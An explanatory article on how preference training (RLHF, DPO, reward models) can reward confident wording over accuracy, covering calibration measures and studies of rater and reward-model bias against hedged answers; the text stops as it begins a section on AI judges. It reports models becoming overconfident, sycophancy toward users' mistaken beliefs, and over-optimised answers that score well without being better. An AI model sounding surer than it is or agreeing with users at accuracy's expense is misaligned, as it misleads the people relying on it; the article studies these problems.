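# How training on human preferences can reward confident wording over accuracy, and how small rater biases grow

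## How does training on human preferences work, and what does it mean for a model to be calibrated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. Before this tuning, the model has been trained to predict text from a large part of the web, so it continues whatever text it receives, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025) last revised in November 2026, compares a base model with a tuned one. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version, answers in two sentences and stops.

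Developers use human judgement because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either. Training then rewards whatever raters like, including qualities they might not defend on reflection. A confident tone would be one of these.

### One round of training

A round of RLHF begins with a model that can already answer questions, usually because its developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. For each of many thousands of prompts, the developers sample two answers from the model. A rater, a person whose choices become training labels, reads both and picks one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT and set the pattern for later work, used about 33,000 prompts for this stage and collected comparisons faster by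 having raters rank between four and nine answers at once.

The answer a rater chooses only has to seem better than the one beside it, so it can still be wrong. Some raters also score how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer won, so the data doesn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

Next comes the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. To build one, developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

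P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to every answer changes nothing.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the gap between two rewards from observed choices. If raters prefer A to B 55 times in 100, A's reward exceeds B's by the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training moves the reward model toward this gap by minimizing a loss of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each comparison. When choices split 55 to 45, the average loss is lowest where σ of the gap equals 0.55.

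A shared leaning among raters is therefore a different kind of problem from carelessness. Random clicks pull the gap towards zero without favouring either side. But if raters lean 55 to 45 towards some irrelevant feature, collecting more comparisons only measures that leaning more exactly and doesn't remove it.

In the last step the developers tune the language model itself, which in this role has the name "policy": a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. They sample fresh answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They do not maximise reward alone, however. The usual objective is

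average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the model from which the tuning started. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, across answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the new policy often gives answers that the reference model would almost never give.

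The penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the model it started from. Without it, the policy tends to find answers that score well for reasons unrelated to quality, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences and is fitted on a limited sample of answers. This is called over-optimisation, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives it as the reason for applying the penalty at every token.

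The number β is the optimisation strength. A larger β weakens the penalty for straying from the starting model, so training pushes harder towards high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β in this sense. Lambert and many others instead multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β means gentler training. Their β is the inverse of this one.

### The ideal solution

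The objective has an exact solution if one imagines that training can set the probability of every answer freely. Multiply the objective by −β, so that the task becomes one of minimising. What remains to minimise is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of

log(new probability / old probability) − β × reward

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the old probability by exp(β × reward). These products no longer add up to one, so divide them by their sum, Z. The expression is then the KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference model, minus log Z, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is the reweighted reference model:

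new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 7.4 when β is 2. An answer that the reference model would never give still has zero probability after training. In this idealised picture, training therefore only shifts probability among answers the model could already produce, which usually include both a confident and a hesitant version of the same answer.

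Real training only approximates this, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. As Shapira and colleagues note, PPO comes close when it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, and many runs stop well short. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* and set the penalty coefficient at 0.0001, a β of 10,000. Taken literally, the formula would then multiply the odds by e^2000 for a reward gap of 0.2. Their policy trained for 6,000 steps, and stopping there must have limited its movement at least as much as the penalty did.

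### Other ways to push towards the same preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It solves the exponential solution for the reward, so an answer's reward equals, up to a constant, (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability). The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting loss depends only on the policy, the reference model and the raters' choices, and developers can train the policy on it directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results similar to or better than existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning of settings. Lambert's summary of later comparisons puts DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, but DPO remains popular because it is much simpler. A bias in the raters' comparisons still gets into a DPO model, because the policy also serves as a reward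 model.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. N takes the place of β, and a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. Researchers find the method convenient for studying which answers a reward model scores highly, because it avoids the complications of a training run.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Leading models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the reward depends on a test rather than a person's preference. Much of the preference data now comes from other language models, and Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not publicly known. Preference training still has the most influence on tone and style, including how certain or doubtful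 a model sounds.

Training on human preferences can produce confident wording or hedging, depending on which the comparisons reward. Lambert's account of over-optimisation mentions wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and it lists hedging among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration therefore provides a standard for judging whether a model sounds too sure. The example below uses an invented model that answers 100 questions and attaches a confidence percentage to each answer.

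| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The model is slightly underconfident at the bottom, accurate in the middle, and badly overconfident at the top, where half its answers lie. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It is the average gap, with each row weighted by its share of the answers:

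ECE = (0.20 × 10) + (0.30 × 0) + (0.50 × 20) = 12 points, or 0.12

With real data, where confidence can take any value, researchers first sort the answers by confidence into bins of equal width. The measure uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If they did cancel, this model would look better calibrated than it is, because its average confidence of 76% is only 8 points above its accuracy of 68%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits the measure to Naeini and colleagues.

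A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to trust. For example, if the same model gave every answer 68% confidence, its ECE would be zero. So researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. The model in the table scores about 0.54.

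Miscalibration was a problem in neural networks before chatbots. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that it got worse even as the networks made fewer classification errors. The best simple fix was often temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This corrects a classifier's probabilities, but by itself it doesn't stop a language model from writing "I'm certain that" in front of a guess.

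### Three things that go by the name of confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and "confidence" can mean these internal probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence in its answer is the largest of its probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled to add up to one. Confidence is harder to measure in free prose because no single token represents the answer, and averaging the probabilities of all the tokens mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing.

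A model can also express confidence by writing a number, such as "73%". In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompt models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, rather than reading it off its internal probabilities, so preference training can change it directly.

Most users see only the wording of an answer. It may contain a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", a strengthener such as "I'm certain that", or neither, in which case readers tend to take the statement as certain. Researchers use the term "verbalised confidence" for both this wording and written numbers.

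Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared internal probabilities, written percentages and hedged wording in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated and written percentages the worst, with hedged wording in between. The models tended to write percentages in multiples of five. Asking for a hedge also made the internal probabilities less well calibrated. Their mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.11 when the model simply answered and 0.28 when it also had to express its confidence in words. On a smaller set of open questions, hedged wording had a lower ECE than average token probability (0.49 against 0.54), but both errors are very large.

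In the same experiments, instruction-tuned models generally had worse-calibrated internal probabilities than their base models but better-calibrated verbalised confidence. A finding that some kind of training "harms calibration" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

Calibration is also difficult to measure from wording, because someone has to decide how much confidence each hedge expresses. Terranova and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers with varying degrees of certainty and asked for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in each. For English, the average range was 39% to 61%. Japanese readers took strongly worded answers as less certain than readers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi readers tended to take weakly worded ones as more certain. Words like "probably" don't correspond to a fixed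 percentage, so any calibration score for prose depends on the conversion the researchers chose.

RLHF trains a model on whole answers, including their wording, but a rater comparing two answers often cannot check which is right. Do raters favour confident wording for its own sake? If they do, when does training turn a slight preference for it into a model that sounds sure whether or not it is right?

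## Do human raters favour confident wording?

Raters seem to be biased against answers that express doubt, though the penalty is small where researchers have measured it. There is much less evidence that they reward answers for claiming certainty, which is the bias people usually describe.

### Raters prefer plain statements

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. To build a list of hedges and strengtheners, they first put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine chat models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, mostly with prompts that asked for some expression of certainty. They read through the replies for recurring phrases and found 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners. They then refined text-matching patterns for these phrases until hand checks showed over 90% accuracy.

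They then looked for such wording in four preference datasets that the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. One of the four has "synthetic" in its name, so some labels may not come from people. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95%. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so these rates imply that a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time and a text with a strengthener about 48%. If raters had no preference, both figures would be 50%.

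In direct comparisons, Zhou and colleagues also found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones, and chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. If these percentages are differences between win rates, a 9% gap is a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, or a reward gap of 0.18 in the Bradley-Terry formula. But the three results don't fit on one scale. If plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9 points and strengthened texts beat hedged ones by 8, plain texts should beat hedged ones by about 17, not 9. Something other than wording, such as the topic or the quality of the answers, probably affects these numbers too.

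The reward model ranked the three kinds of wording in the same order. The researchers had it score questions such as "What is the capital of X?" followed only by the opening of a reply, like "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The gap between plain openings and hedges would mean that plain statements win 99.7% of the time, which is very different from the raters' own choices. Because it is odd to score a reply that stops before the answer, the order is more informative than the size of the gaps.

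Zhou and colleagues tested how readers respond to such wording with a trivia game about the capitals of countries that few people know well. Twenty-five Americans each saw 106 questions, along with the opening of an AI agent's reply to each one, but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, called Marvin, or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin about as often after a plain opening as after a strengthener, and hardly ever after a hedge.

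| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Average reward score | How often readers relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | – | – | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 | 9.5% |

Milder phrases divided the players: 44% relied on "I think it's" and 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's".

On this evidence, a model that learned from these comparisons would drop "I'm not sure" but have no reason to add strengtheners such as "I'm certain". It would still come across as certain, because readers trust a plain statement almost as much as one with a strengthener. The common claim that raters "reward confidence" is therefore roughly right about the effect, but wrong about the wording. Anyone who looked for overconfidence by counting strengtheners would miss most of it.

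Zhou and colleagues also gave their prompts to three GPT-3 models (base, instruction-tuned and RLHF) and to LLaMA-2 models before and after tuning. The base and instruction-tuned models produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models did the reverse. Strengtheners could come to outnumber hedges even if raters never favoured them over plain statements. If plain statements earn the highest reward and hedges the lowest, training makes both kinds of marker rarer relative to plain statements, and hedges decline the most. Consistent with this explanation, the chat models used either kind in no more than about 5% of answers unless a prompt elicited it. The comparison can't show that RLHF alone caused the change, because developers may alter other things between versions.

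### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

Confident wording could also affect training by making raters worse at spotting mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by varying the tone of answers. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated their assertiveness.

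An instruction like this could change both how many errors a model makes and how many a reader notices, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Errors that crowdworkers reported | Errors that careful checking found |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
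| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were about twice as likely as the cautious ones to contain a factual error, but crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. They had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so access to the information was not enough to make them catch the errors.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The 300 answers covered five styles, because the researchers also tested simple and complex language. If they divided the answers evenly, each style had about 60, so 24.6% is about 15 answers and 12.5% is seven or eight. The researchers note that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they probably had fewer errors because they made fewer claims. None of this explains why crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style that had the most.

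A rater's overall score may not make up for this. In an earlier experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The penalty for refusing matters for hedging because the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

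Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since good answers may sound more assertive. Crowdworkers also rated assertiveness by judging how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a well-argued answer is persuasive whatever its tone. The averages by style are more useful. Cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings, while assertive ones scored only slightly above answers written without a style instruction. As in the preference datasets, expressing doubt lowered ratings more than extra assertiveness raised them.

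Hosking and colleagues also offer evidence about training. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least assertive. Cohere had fine-tuned it on preference scores but had not used reinforcement learning on the model's own newly generated answers. As the researchers say, this evidence is preliminary, because the two models differ in size, data and developer. Command's results show that a model can earn good ratings without sounding especially assertive.

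### The related bias towards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses some of the same preference data to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicted the raters' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

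No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also helped. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without some of the data or features, an authoritative tone was sometimes the strongest predictor.

This seems to conflict with the finding that raters don't favour strengtheners, especially as both analyses used Anthropic's data. Different definitions may explain the conflict. GPT-4 had to pick the more "authoritative and assertive" answer, and it would pick a plain statement over a hedged one. If raters penalised hedging, they would therefore appear in this analysis to prefer authority, even if they gave no credit for "I'm certain".

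Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly, with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and an answer that persuasively agreed with the mistake. The workers couldn't use the internet or otherwise check facts. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness and scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

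More recent evidence suggests that the bias towards agreement is weaker and less general than this work might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. The difference was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

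The gaps were often largest where the user was right, so part of the apparent bias came from raters recognising good answers. Where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that preferences differed widely across seven datasets. There is no reason to expect the penalty for hedging to be more uniform. The rates from Zhou and colleagues combine four datasets, so a strong penalty in one could hide a weak or absent penalty in another.

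### People can also value honest doubt

Studies of trust in AI advice are more mixed than the ratings. Some suggest that people trust a confident style. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a human or a language model tried to persuade them of an answer. The human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the models. The researchers suggest that the models' emphatic style helped them persuade people, but the models' writing could have differed in other ways too.

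Surface features other than confidence also affect people's judgements. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Cautious answers were shorter, so length may explain some of their low ratings.

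In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, people who received a risk warning reported less trust in language models on every scale than people who saw no warning. But the two groups were about equally confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the AI. If people rate answers as they rate trust, a warning could lower an answer's rating even when it doesn't make people less confident in their decisions.

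Other results favour expressed uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty raised people's trust, satisfaction and accuracy. There is also a small counterexample in preference data. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared the choices of people and of three language models acting as judges. People leaned against answers that focused on concrete structures and processes "rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty", while all three models leaned towards them. This is weak evidence about hedging, because an answer can embrace uncertainty as a theme without expressing doubt about its own claims.

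Differences in what people learn afterwards may explain much of the disagreement. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, describes research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they turned out to be wrong. Trust in people who hedged held up better. Zhou and colleagues found that readers can also learn to use hedges as a guide. In a second version of their game, new players saw full answers and learned after each of 50 questions whether they had decided well. When Marvin hedged only on wrong answers and used strengtheners only on right ones, players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

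Raters usually see an answer once, choose, and move on, so they feel the appeal of a confident answer without experiencing the consequences when it is wrong.

### Why a rater might mark down a hedge

Lack of time is one likely reason. Hosking and colleagues paid workers £0.60 to check each pair of answers for errors, a median of more than £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Checking one unfamiliar fact could take that long, whereas anyone can notice an answer's tone immediately.

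First impressions may influence the rest of the judgement. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make its facts false. A hedge could have a similar effect if it makes the writer seem incompetent. That would explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although careful checking found fewer.

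Raters may also bring habits from conversation. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people hedge to be polite or to avoid blame as well as to express doubt. A rater used to this could reasonably read a model's "I can't be certain" as evasion.

But hedged answers can lose more often than others even when raters have no bias against hedging, because hedged answers may be wrong more often. In the multiple-choice tests by Zhou and colleagues, answers with a hedge were correct 32% of the time and answers with a strengthener 53%. A rater who always knew which answers were correct, cared about nothing else, and picked at random when both were right or both were wrong would choose the strengthened answer 60.5% of the time and the hedged one 39.5%. This assumes that the two answers' chances of being right are independent. The 21-point gap is larger than the 8% that the researchers found in real preference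 data. The calculation probably overstates the gap, because models may hedge more on hard questions, while a rater compares two answers to the same question.

Hedging on a correct answer also does harm. In the trivia game, relying on Marvin earned a point if the answer was right and lost a point if it was wrong, while looking it up earned nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, relying on it earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a hedge that makes the player look it up helps when p is below one half and hurts when p is above. If a wrong answer lost four points instead of one, the hedge would help up to a probability of 80%. The right amount of hedging depends on how much harm a mistake does, which a rater usually has to guess.

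Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake in the first 20 questions of the game. In one version Marvin hedged on five correct answers, and in another it used strengtheners on five wrong ones. Needless hedging did more harm at first. Players made the right decision 66% of the time in those early rounds, compared with 76% for players with the overconfident Marvin. After Marvin's wording became accurate, players who had seen too much hedging recovered to 98%, but those who had seen false certainty reached only 86%. These figures are rough because each version had 25 players, but they suggest that a rater judging a single answer has some reason to dislike needless hedges, and that the damage from false certainty lasts longer.

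Researchers would need to show raters the same answer with and without a hedge, for both correct and incorrect answers, to separate bias from good judgement. A fair rater would prefer the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong, while a biased rater would prefer the plain version both times. The counts from preference datasets can't distinguish the two, because they don't record which answers were correct.

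The training data also omits the distinction, recording only that the hedged answer lost. If it lost because it was wrong, a model could earn more reward by getting the answer right. It could also give the same wrong answer without the hedge, which is easier to learn and may earn just as much reward if raters don't notice the error.

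## Does the reward model learn the raters' bias?

If raters choose hedged answers slightly less often than plain ones, for whatever reason, a reward model can predict their choices better by scoring hedged answers lower. Tests on trained reward models show this penalty, and it is often large enough that a plain wrong answer scores higher than a hedged right one.

A simplified reward model that scores each answer as s + w × h shows how this happens. Here h is 1 if the answer contains a hedge and 0 if it doesn't, w is the reward for hedging, and s covers everything else. If both answers hedge, or neither does, w cancels out. If only one does, the model predicts a probability p that the hedged answer wins. Training lowers w in proportion to p when the hedged answer loses, and raises w in proportion to 1 − p when it wins. These changes balance when the average p equals the share of these comparisons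 that hedged answers won. If they win 48 times in 100 and the answers are otherwise equally good, w settles at ln(48/52), or about −0.08.

The penalty also reflects errors that s misses. In the multiple-choice tests by Zhou and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than answers with a strengthener. If the reward model fails to detect some of these errors, s won't account for them and training will lower w instead, because a hedge helps to predict that an answer is bad. The reward model can therefore penalise hedging even if the raters cared only about accuracy.

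### Why more labels do not help

Random error in a measured win rate shrinks as the dataset grows. For a split near 50 to 50, the standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, that is 5 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish a true split of 52 to 48 from an even one. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.5 points, so the same split is four standard errors from even, and with a million it is forty.

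Careless raters hardly change this. If raters click at random in a fifth of the comparisons, a 52 to 48 split becomes 51.6 to 48.4, which is still detectable in a large dataset.

These totals include only comparisons in which exactly one answer hedges. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in about 5% of the texts they searched. If each answer hedges at that rate, independently of the other, about 9% of comparisons qualify, and a dataset needs roughly 110,000 comparisons to contain 10,000 that do.

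This shows that the data contains the raters' bias, but not that a reward model will learn it. On the informative comparisons, predicting a 52 to 48 split instead of an even one lowers the average loss by only about 0.1%. A lightly trained model might miss such a small gain, so the question needs experiments.

### A slight leaning can become a consistent preference

The clearest link between training labels and reward models comes from features other than hedging. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used technical jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time.

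They then tested four reward models trained on the collection. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half the pairs. Across the study's five features, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

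Some of this gap is simple arithmetic. If a reward model subtracts 0.08 from every hedged answer, then whenever two answers differ only in the hedge, it will score the plain one higher, even though the raters behind its training data chose plain answers only 52% of the time. A near-unanimous result in this kind of test therefore shows that the penalty is consistent, but not that it is large. To measure its size, researchers have to compare it with the effect of something that should matter more, such as correctness.

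Arithmetic can't explain why the reward models favoured jargon even though most people disliked it. Perhaps jargon accompanied better answers in the training data, and the models learned to reward the jargon itself. The five features did not include hedging. The closest was vagueness, which meant making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The reward models favoured it much more than people did, but a vague answer can still sound confident, so they could still penalise hedging.

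### Tests with confidence scores

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers with a high confidence score. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test set in which one answer in each pair is labelled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). They added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and attached a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

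The experiment had four conditions. The first used the original pairs without scores. The second compared each chosen answer with itself, once with a high score and once with a low one, and the third did the same for rejected answers. The fourth gave the rejected answer a high score and the chosen answer a low one. The table shows the results for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and for Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a DPO model that also serves as a reward model. The percentages exclude ties.

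| Condition | What the percentage counts | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | Rejected answer wins | 8% | 25% |
| Chosen answer against itself | High confidence wins | 97% | 60% |
| Rejected answer against itself | High confidence wins | 87% | 59% |
| Scores favour the rejected answer | Rejected answer wins | 59% | 36% |

The last row best shows the size of the bias. Without scores, ArmoRM ranked the worse answer first in 8% of pairs. Adding a single line of random numbers raised this to 59%. The rate for Tulu 2 DPO changed much less.

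Leng and colleagues repeated the test on 15 reward models, with and without the prompt that asks for a score. With the prompt, all 15 favoured high confidence on rejected answers, and the median model did so 83% of the time. Without it, the median fell to 63%, and two models favoured low confidence. UltraRM 13B did so slightly, while StableLM 2 12B Chat chose high confidence only 39% of the time. In the fourth condition, ten of the 15 models ranked the worse answer first in most pairs with the prompt, but none did without it.

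The prompt therefore accounts for much of the effect. It describes the score as the writer's certainty that the answer is "accurate or helpful", which makes a low score look like evidence against the answer. A person who couldn't check the answer might reasonably treat a low score the same way.

A rejected answer is also not necessarily wrong. In an example from Leng and colleagues, the rejected answer gives reasonable instructions for detailing a car, which are to wash it, vacuum the interior, and polish and wax the paint. "Confidence: 2" would be a strange score for that answer, so preferring a higher one is hardly a mistake. A fair test needs answers that are definitely right or wrong.

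### Tests with hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on reward models. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The same experiment on human raters would separate bias from good judgement.

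A reward model that is capable of the task should, they argue, rank the four possible answers like this:

correct ≥ correct with a hedge ≥ wrong with a hedge ≥ wrong

The hedge may cost a correct answer something, but never more than being wrong would.

They tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and were trained the same way on different base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from AllenAI, also builds on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, the project whose training data Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges. The first two columns below are simple averages over the four benchmarks, ignoring ties.

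| Reward model | Wrong answer scores higher without the hedge | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 95% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 87% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 95% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 74% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 66% | 40% | 9.4 points |

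All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, which reverses the end of the ideal ranking. These pairs differ only in the hedge, so the high percentages show that the models penalize hedging consistently. The last column shows that the penalty is also large. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average, and even the best model then did only slightly better than chance.

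DeBERTa picked the correct answer only about half the time even without hedges, so its small loss in accuracy doesn't show that it treats hedged answers fairly. Doing well on a general test of reward models evidently doesn't prevent bias against hedged answers either. The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues ran their tests, yet on the mathematics questions it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

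A reward model should favour hedged answers more when it can't identify the right answer. To test this, Fein and colleagues looked separately at questions on which each model had ranked the wrong answer first. The leading Skywork model still scored the correct answer higher without a hedge 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. It scored the correct answer higher without a hedge 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24% of the time when it hadn't. It also scored wrong answers higher with a hedge 63% of the time there. So a reward model can learn something close to the right behaviour, but this one did so on only one of the four benchmarks.

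The results were similar for confidence labels. The researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and checked whether the label that earned the highest reward correlated with the model getting the question right. The better models did connect confidence with correctness, though weakly, with correlations of 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model and 0.27 for AllenAI's. The correlations were only 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen models and almost zero for DeBERTa.

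### AI judges also penalise hedges

Replacing human raters with a language model could make a bias more uniform, because a single model applies the same bias to every comparison. In a group of human raters, some dislike hedges and others appreciate them, so their preferences partly cancel.

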